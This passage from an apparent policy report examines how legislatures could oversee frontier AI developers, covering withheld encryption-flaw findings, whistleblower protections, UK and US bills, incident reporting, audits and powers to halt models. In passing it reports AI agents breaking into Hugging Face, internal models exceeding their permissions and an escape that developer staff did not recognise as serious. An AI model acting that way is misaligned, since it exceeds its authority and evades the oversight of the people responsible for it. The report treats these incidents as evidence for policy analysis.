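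The NSA had already announced part of this on 2 December, when it said that AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries that impact the security" of some systems now in use, according to PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026). The official warnings were hard to reconcile. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) compares a notice from the NSA alone, which called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", with a joint statement that day in which the NSA and two other federal bodies said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. Both could be true if an attack would take so much computing power that only a government could carry it out, and only against a few valuable targets. A legislator voting on money for a faster encryption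 upgrade would still want to know which warning to plan for.

The case for withholding is stronger here than for METR's evidence. The maker of a faulty program can patch it, after which publication does less harm. A weakness in the mathematics behind encryption affects every product that relies on it, and organisations have to replace the method, which normally takes years. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to take several years to replace it in their own systems and now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. Attackers can also record encrypted messages today and decrypt them later, and no upgrade would protect messages already recorded.

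The developers' earlier conduct also supports their case. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes attacks on HAWK, a newer digital signature scheme, and on a reduced version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use, so publishing them let researchers study them while giving criminals little to exploit.

Still, two companies found the December weaknesses separately, which suggests that a third could. Secrecy gives defenders more time, but they have to use it without knowing which of their systems are most exposed.

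It is less obvious why the public can't know roughly when the companies found the weaknesses. An exact date might help a rival work out which model was responsible, but it would also show how long officials waited before warning banks and hospitals. VandeHei reported that the companies and the administration had been discussing the subject since the summer, that officials had asked the companies to pause this research, and that it was unclear whether all of them had. The NSA has since disputed reports that it asked for a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). A committee could settle whether it did by asking both sides for their messages.

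### What a legislature could check without publication

A complete attack on a cipher is easy to prove. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, discusses the HAWK attack, which runs in a few hours against a weakened version of the scheme, and explains that anyone with the code can check whether it recovers the secret keys. The company could also prove to the committee that the attack works without sharing its code or method with anyone outside. A government laboratory could create new key pairs, give the company only the public keys, and check whether it returned the matching secret keys.

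That test probably wouldn't work for the December findings. VandeHei wrote that the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. A computer-checked proof can help when an attack is faster but still impractical. But *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* warns that such a proof depends heavily on the wording of the theorem, which human experts often have to check. A committee would therefore need cryptographers with clearances. Many of the best ones work for the NSA, which would be awkward if the committee was also examining how the NSA had handled the discoveries.

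Legislators could ask for much of what they need without understanding the mathematics, including when each company told the government, which official decided what to publish, and which essential services still use the affected methods. They could also check part of the upgrade the companies promised from outside, because anyone who connects to a website can see what kind of encryption it offers. An auditor would have to check the internal systems.

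The most useful question about METR's report is whether the redacted evidence narrows the range between 1.1 and 2.9. An adviser could read the full version in a secure room and answer that without revealing trade secrets. The evidence might not narrow the range, because METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations and researchers on both sides were very uncertain about it. Even if Anthropic gave Byrne the unredacted report, he would need someone to help him interpret it.

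### Technical advisers

After the jailbreaking briefing in April, Andy Ogles, chairman of the House cybersecurity subcommittee, told reporters that AI was "advancing so rapidly and Congress is light years behind", Axios reported. Congress once employed more people to help with such subjects.

| Body | Approximate size | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), closed in 1995 | 140 permanent staff and $20 million a year | Long studies for congressional committees |
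| GAO's science and technology team, created in 2019 | More than 100 staff, up from about 50 at the start | Technology assessments, short briefings and advice to committees |
| UK Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) | 15 to 20 staff, plus doctoral students on short placements | Briefings of a few pages for MPs and peers |
| European Parliament's Panel for the Future of Science and Technology (STOA) | 27 MEPs, with less than €1 million a year for outside studies | Studies and events, mostly with outside experts |

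The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) answered to a board split evenly between Democrats and Republicans and between the House and Senate. It knew this subject well, having published *Defending Secrets, Sharing Data* in 1987, a study of encryption that examined how much influence the NSA should have over civilian codes. Congress stopped funding the office in 1995, when a new Republican majority was cutting spending and wanted to start with Congress's own budget. The House also cut its committee staff by about a third that year.

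Critics complained that the OTA's studies took too long, and they had a point. A major study could take well over a year, so one started at the announcement of Anthropic's Mythos Preview would still be unfinished. Losing the staff, whom a committee could telephone before a hearing, probably hurt Congress more than losing the studies. Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so it would only need to fund the office to reopen it.

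GAO's team is the closest replacement. It writes two-page summaries as well as long assessments, and can draw on GAO's right to inspect agency records. POST and STOA have no power to demand information from anyone. They also cover all of science and technology, so only a few of their people can work on AI at any time.

Commons committees can quickly and cheaply hire specialist advisers by the day. Byrne's committee could appoint someone who has tested frontier models to read METR's report. It is difficult to find an adviser who is both knowledgeable and independent, because many of the people who know these models best work for a developer, have worked for one, or might want to.

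### Employees who report concerns

An employee may already know what a committee would need months to discover, but employees who speak publicly often give their conclusions without the evidence, as METR had to. Koopman reported that after Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, he told the BBC that people inside AI companies were "genuinely frightened". Others in the industry disputed his warnings, and MPs couldn't judge who was right without seeing what had frightened those people.

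No general federal law in the United States protects a private-sector employee who reports that an AI model is dangerous when no law has been broken. Securities law protects people who report suspected fraud on investors to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and bars companies from using contracts to stop them. That helps if a company has lied to its shareholders about safety. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced a bipartisan bill to protect AI employees more broadly, but Congress does not appear to have passed it.

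California, where most of the leading developers are based, has gone further. Since January 2026, a state law has protected employees of frontier developers who report a specific and substantial danger to public safety posed by a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. However, a risk counts as catastrophic only if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The law also covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the most serious safety risks, so an engineer on another team who noticed agents posting on a strange German website might not qualify.

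A separate California law protects employees who testify to a public body holding an inquiry, but only if they reasonably believe that their information reveals a violation of the law. An employee could plausibly meet that condition when testifying about the July incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. An employee whose only concern was that the company was building its next model too quickly would have a harder time meeting it.

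British law is broader in one respect, because the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects workers who reasonably believe that someone's health or safety is in danger, even if nobody has broken the law. They get the strongest protection when they report to their employer or to a body on an official list. MPs are on the list, but only for matters within the remit of a regulator that is also on it. No British regulator is responsible for frontier models, and AISI does not appear to be on the list, so a worker worried about a model's hacking ability would have to find a listed regulator whose remit covers the concern. The act also doesn't protect anyone who commits an offence by speaking, which excludes most leaks covered by the Official Secrets Act.

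The EU's whistleblower directive covers contractors, shareholders and job applicants as well as employees. Since 2 August 2026 it has applied to reports of breaches of the AI Act, and the AI Office has run an anonymous channel for such reports since November 2025. People can go to the authorities without telling their employer first, and can go public if the authorities fail to act in time or if the danger is imminent. But the directive doesn't cover classified information, and it is unclear how much it would help an employee in San Francisco, where the logs probably are.

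### What confidentiality agreements can still prevent

In May 2024 Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees risked losing shares they had already earned unless they signed agreements never to criticise the company. For some, the shares were most of what they owned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who testified to MPs in October 2026, refused to sign. After the story appeared, OpenAI said it would not enforce the agreements and released former employees from them. Several whistleblowers then complained to the SEC that the company's contracts had also discouraged staff from talking to regulators.

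British and EU law override any contract that would stop someone from making a protected report. A US statute lets people give trade secrets to a government official in confidence if they do so solely to report a suspected violation of law. But an agreement can stop an employee from giving internal documents to a journalist, or from telling a legislator about a practice that is reckless but legal. It can also bind outside testers, so Byrne can't simply ask METR's staff for the redacted evidence they have seen.

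Employees with security clearances are bound by criminal law as well as by contracts. Under a federal statute, disclosing classified information about codes is a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison, but the statute allows people to give such information to a congressional committee "upon lawful demand". A private confidentiality agreement doesn't excuse a witness from obeying a subpoena. An employee who wants to talk but fears a lawsuit may therefore prefer a subpoena to an invitation to testify.

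## Turning scrutiny into legal duties

A subpoena gets one committee one set of documents, and someone has to know they exist before asking for them. A law can make every developer report the same events to the same office, even if no legislator has thought to ask about them. In early December 2026, Britain was close to passing a cyber-security law with a clause on AI. California already had a law on frontier models, and Congress had several bills but no law.

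### How a finding becomes law

A select committee can only make recommendations. The government can accept a recommendation, reject it, or support it in principle without acting on it. Even if the government accepts, a minister has to compete with other departments for parliamentary time for a bill, and both Houses have to pass it.

An amendment is quicker because the bill already has parliamentary time. Any MP or peer can propose one. The government can usually defeat it in the Commons but has no majority in the Lords, so ministers sometimes avoid defeat there by promising their own version. An amendment has to fit the subject of the bill, so a clause in a cyber-security bill can deal with models that attack computers, but not with models that help someone make a biological weapon.

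Members can introduce whole bills, as Sobel did on superintelligence. Every bill in Congress formally comes from a member, so introducing one proves little. Members introduce more than 10,000 bills in a typical two-year Congress, and only a few per cent become law. MEPs can't introduce EU laws, but they can ask the Commission to propose one and then amend the proposal.

Congress can also attach conditions to money. In December 2025 it withheld a quarter of the Defense Secretary's travel budget until the Pentagon gave committees unedited video of American strikes on boats. A similar clause could withhold some of the Commerce Department's budget until the department's testing centre published its results. But this works only on bodies that spend public money, so it would apply to a developer only through a government contract. The executive can also use this method against state legislatures.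 In December 2025 Trump told the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states whose AI laws the department considered onerous.

### How often committees get what they ask for

Meghan Benton and Meg Russell's *Assessing the Impact of Parliamentary Oversight Committees* (2013) draws on the same research as *Selective Influence*, the study in which British governments accepted about 40% of the recommendations of seven select committees between 1997 and 2010. One of the seven was a predecessor of Byrne's committee. Benton and Russell sampled the committees' reports, tracked what the government did about each recommendation, and interviewed people on both sides. About a third of the recommendations for significant policy changes succeeded, some of them years later.

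That is better than most people would guess, but the figure has limits. Committees sometimes recommend what a department already plans to do, and a count can't separate those cases from real influence. Government replies are often vague, so a researcher has to judge whether "we will consider this" counts as acceptance. One party governed with a majority throughout the period. The study also ends just as MPs began electing committee chairs, which probably made committees more independent.

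A third is therefore a reasonable starting guess for an ambitious report on AI, though perhaps a little high for one that needs new legislation.

### "Guardrails for growth"

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published that kind of report on 18 November 2026. Its eleven members, who come from three parties, identified ten gaps in British law on AI safety, most of which had already caused trouble that year or the year before.

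| Gap | A recent example |
|---|---|
| No definition of unacceptable harms or risk thresholds | OpenAI decides for itself how dangerous its models are |
| No legal right of access to models | AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 before release |
| No independent check on safety claims | METR studied Anthropic by invitation, and Anthropic could redact the report |
| Too little control over training, internal use and containment | The main model in the July break-in was an internal one |
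| No duty to show that a model is safe before release | Google published its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model |
| No compulsory incident reports | Meta confirmed its break-in after a journalist had reported it |
| No power to restrict or halt a model | Washington took two Anthropic models offline in June; London had no such power |
| Too few safeguards for irreversible releases | Nobody can recall an open-weight model |
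| Weak liability and redress | Developers can pass liability to the businesses that use their models |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | No British regulator is responsible for frontier models, so staff may have no official body to tell |

The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published in September, found that developers had far too much freedom to pass liability on to customers, who were often less powerful and worse placed to prevent harm. It also criticised the lack of coordination among the many regulators that dealt with some of AI's harms. Two committees with different remits had now called for new law within about two months of each other.

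Byrne's committee thought no single approach would be enough and suggested that Britain might need five: targeted laws against known risks, a general duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. A targeted law requires a specific action, such as reporting a break-in within a day. Under a general duty, the developer must work out how to prevent harm, and a regulator or court judges afterwards whether it did enough. A general duty stays useful for longer, but it needs a regulator that understands the technology.

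AISI's staff of more than 100 technical specialists makes it an attractive candidate for regulator, but developers might be less open with testers who could fine them. A separate regulator could use AISI's results without affecting AISI's relationships with developers, though it would have to compete with AISI and the companies for the same few experts. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) recalled that Parliament's early laws on child labour in factories achieved little until 1833, when it created an inspectorate with four inspectors for thousands of mills.

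The government has until 18 January 2027 to reply to the report. Its closest thing to a response so far is Prime Minister Burnham's evidence of 30 November, which Byrne transcribed. Burnham did not promise a bill, and his four principles leave out liability and whistleblowers.

### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

Ministers already had a bill they could use. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, updates rules for organisations the country depends on, such as energy, water, transport and health services. It extends those rules to data centres and to companies that manage other firms' computer systems. As introduced, it allowed fines of up to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher.

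According to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), an organisation must send a first notice within 24 hours of learning of a serious incident and a fuller report within 72 hours. The NCSC receives both. The duty covers some break-ins that haven't yet disrupted anything. Data centres and digital service companies must also warn customers the incident has probably harmed.

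These duties fall on the victims of attacks. A British data centre would have to report a break-in by an AI agent, but might not know that an agent was responsible, let alone whose. The developer could find out from its logs, but building the model would not by itself oblige it to report the break-in.

In January PauseAI UK (2026) suggested that the bill require reports to record whether an AI system was involved, and require the NCSC's incident team to pass the technical details to AISI within 72 hours. The group also objected that ministers would have to report to Parliament on the law only once every five years. At the pace AISI measured in February, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete would double nearly thirteen times between reports. That trend may well not last, but five years is still far too long.

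On 12 October, Narayan (2026) told MPs in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* that ministers were considering how the bill could better protect essential services from new threats. A week later, they tabled an amendment on AI. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment would help the government understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, with secondary legislation and a consultation to follow.

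The amendment appears to give ministers powers over frontier developers, including foreign ones. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, explains that if an energy company or data centre relied on a model, the model's developer could count as a "critical supplier" under the bill. Ministers could then inspect the developer, test its systems or make it run tests, and penalise a refusal. Smith opposes the clause and may be reading it as broadly as possible. Even on that reading, the developer has to matter to an essential British service. An unreleased model in a Californian test environment would probably not qualify, so it is doubtful that the clause would have covered the July break-in.

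Smith's complaint about scrutiny is a good one, because the government added a major power at the last stage for substantial changes, when peers had very little time to examine it. MPs debated Lords amendments on 24 November. But much of the detail will come in secondary legislation, which Parliament can normally accept or reject but not amend. Parliament may therefore give ministers most of the extra control over AI companies that some MPs and peers demanded in the autumn.

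The summer's incidents gave ministers a reason to act whatever the committees did, although the committees made it harder to say that existing rules were enough. In a letter of 4 September, which the House of Commons published, Onwurah had asked whether the rules on reporting incidents were adequate, and the government tabled its clause about six weeks later. Byrne's hearing with the companies took place only six days before the clause appeared, and Narayan had mentioned the bill the day before that hearing, so drafting had probably begun by then. "Guardrails for growth" came a month too late to have caused the amendment.

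Both Houses must agree on the same text before the bill becomes law. The Lords will consider the Commons' latest changes on 7 December. Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has said it will compare the bill's protections with the evidence it hears. It could begin by asking ministers which developers they expect to designate.

### Promises made under threat

A company that expects a law may offer some of what the law would require, in the hope of avoiding the rest. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), by John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett, explains why this can work. Campaigners have to spend time and money to get a law passed, so a company can do just enough to make further campaigning not worthwhile, at a lower cost than complying with the law. The researchers tested this theory on toxic emissions in American states between 1988 and 1992, and found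 that emissions fell faster where more people belonged to environmental groups. This pattern fits the theory, though those states may have differed in other ways.

The theory also predicts that a voluntary promise will usually be weaker than the law it prevents. Both sides can still gain, because they avoid a long political fight and the promise takes effect sooner.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence fits this description fairly well. AI companies signed this set of voluntary commitments with Trump on 29 September 2026, while the Senate was working on a framework for AI. The threat from Congress was probably not their only concern, since the Commerce Department had shown in June that it could take a company's models offline without any new law. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and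 SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors will start work before they have standards to check against.

A threat also loses force if nothing follows it. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models, but more than two years later the party had introduced no bill. Developers therefore had little reason to hurry when Narayan told Byrne in September that every option was under consideration.

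### California and New York

California's SB 53 grew out of a failed bill. In 2024 the state legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of experts for advice. A year later he signed SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure and has no shutdown requirement.

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that develop very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety policy and follow it, describe their risk assessments when they release a model, and report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They must also send that office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but Meta earns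 that much in less than three minutes, so the fine matters less than the embarrassment of a lawsuit.

New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and its duties take effect on 1 January 2027. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California carries out its law will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. The RAISE Act, which borrows heavily from California's law, is an early example of that influence.

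In *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here's the Mistake to Avoid*, Arnold and Amdur (2026) argue that Congress should act instead of the states, because AI is central to national security and foreign relations. They have a point, since California can't tell the NSA what to do or settle a dispute between the US and UK governments over who tests a model first. But only state laws exist so far, and legislators would be unwise to give them up before they have a federal one.

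### The bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), in the newsletter Transformer, compares three federal proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is behind it | Representative Lori Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | A discussion draft with one Republican backer |
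| Distinctive power | The regulator and evaluations common to all three | Approval before an advanced model's release | Government evaluators inside the companies, and limits on how fast capabilities grow |
| Main drawback | No binding federal safety standards | Every advanced release would wait for an official decision | Most measures would take 18 months to start |

Ted Lieu has promoted a fourth proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, which concerns the power to stop a model. All of these proposals lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The new Senate majority may be more receptive, but most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to get past a filibuster, and a bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

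### Incident reports

Under a reporting duty, legislators would learn about incidents that nobody chose to publish, including near misses. They would also learn how often internal models had exceeded their permissions, a figure that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gave the House Democrats.

Whether it did so would depend on the definition of an incident. California's definition is mostly limited to events that cause death, injury or a catastrophe. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to escape control, but only if this greatly increases the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that Californian officials said the Hugging Face break-in fell below the threshold for compulsory reporting. The threshold needs to be improved, because it excluded the best-known AI incident of the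 year.

OpenAI notified the EU authorities about the break-in, according to GovAI, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation. An MEP could ask the Commission what the notice contained and when it arrived.

A lower threshold could discourage companies from looking for incidents. Anthropic found its incidents by searching its own test records, and a company that expected a penalty for each discovery might search fewer. Leaked reports could also reveal flaws that nobody has repaired. Aviation has dealt with the first problem since the 1970s. American pilots can report their own mistakes in confidence to NASA, and if they do so within ten days, the aviation regulator generally won't penalise them for an unintentional violation. An AI law could similarly treat companies leniently if they report promptly and punish concealment severely. To limit leaks, it could let developers send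 the technical details later and through a secure channel. According to Telecompaper, the British bill restricts which countries can receive information under it.

Reports made under a legal duty go to an official, so they don't automatically reach the legislature. California's reports are exempt from public-records requests, though the state may pass them to its legislature. From January 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must produce an anonymised annual summary of them. A summary with no incidents would be strong evidence that the reporting threshold is too high.

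### Access for government testers

Ministers can tell MPs how many models AISI has tested, but nobody has to tell MPs which models it asked for and didn't get. A legal right of access would create a record of both. It would also give testers time to test models before release and let them examine models with the safeguards off, which AISI can now do only if the developer agrees.

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest by putting evaluators inside the companies, where they could see models that never go on sale. But the evaluators might also come to share the company's outlook or hope for a job there. Bank regulators have the same problem with examiners who work inside large banks, and they reduce it by rotating them regularly. Congress could also limit how soon evaluators may join a company they have inspected.

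Defenders have a more serious worry about delay. A model that finds flaws is useful to the people who repair them, but they can't use it while it is being tested. Smith cites GovAI research which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. But Britain had no law on frontier models, so a testing duty can't explain its 7%. Other EU rules probably account for some of the four-percentage-point gap between Britain and the EU. Legislators could also limit the delay by setting a deadline for testing, after which the developer could release the model, and by letting trusted defenders use it in the meantime.

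Government testers can cause incidents too, as AISI did in July when it gave agents internet access. A law that gives them a right to access powerful models should hold them to the same containment and reporting rules as the companies.

### Independent checks

Testers can report what a model can do, but they may not know whether the company followed its own safety policy. An auditor with access to internal records could answer the question about risk levels and safeguards that OpenAI left blank in August.

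The six companies in the White House accord are about to hire auditors, so they can evidently afford audits. A start-up could not, but a revenue threshold like California's would exempt it. Making auditors independent is much harder. A company that chooses and pays its auditor can pick a lenient one, and an auditor that wants to be hired again next year has a reason to be lenient. Very few organisations can do these audits, and even METR depends on the same companies for access.

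Congress faced this problem after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also earned large consulting fees from it. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and created a board to inspect audit firms. An AI law could do the same, and could require auditors to send their full report to the regulator as well as the company. Anthropic could still redact the public version, but an official would have read the redacted parts, and a committee would know whom to ask for them.

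Auditing rules did not end accounting fraud, even though accountants agree on what correct accounts look like. There is no equivalent standard for a safe frontier model, so for now an audit can more reliably check whether a company kept its promises than whether those promises were good enough.

### The power to stop a model

A statute that gives the government the power to stop a model could also require the Commerce Secretary to send the relevant committees written reasons for an order like Lutnick's within a few days. It could let the company challenge those reasons in court and make the order expire after a month unless the secretary justified it again.

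As opponents warn, officials could use the power for political reasons, or stop a model that hospitals and banks rely on to defend themselves. But the American government already has a version of this power through export controls, as it showed in June, and a law that set conditions on its use would make misuse harder. The objections are stronger in Britain and at state level, where no such power exists. Legislators there might sensibly begin with a power to delay a release, not to withdraw a product already in use.

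Approval under the MONITOR Act comes before release, when stopping a model disrupts few people outside the company. Approval alone would not have prevented the July break-in, because the model involved was not being released. To cover that case, an official would need the power to halt a training run or a test, and would have to learn about the danger in time, which depends on incident reports. A regulator could have ordered a halt in May only if OpenAI had been required to report an escape that its own staff had not recognised as serious.
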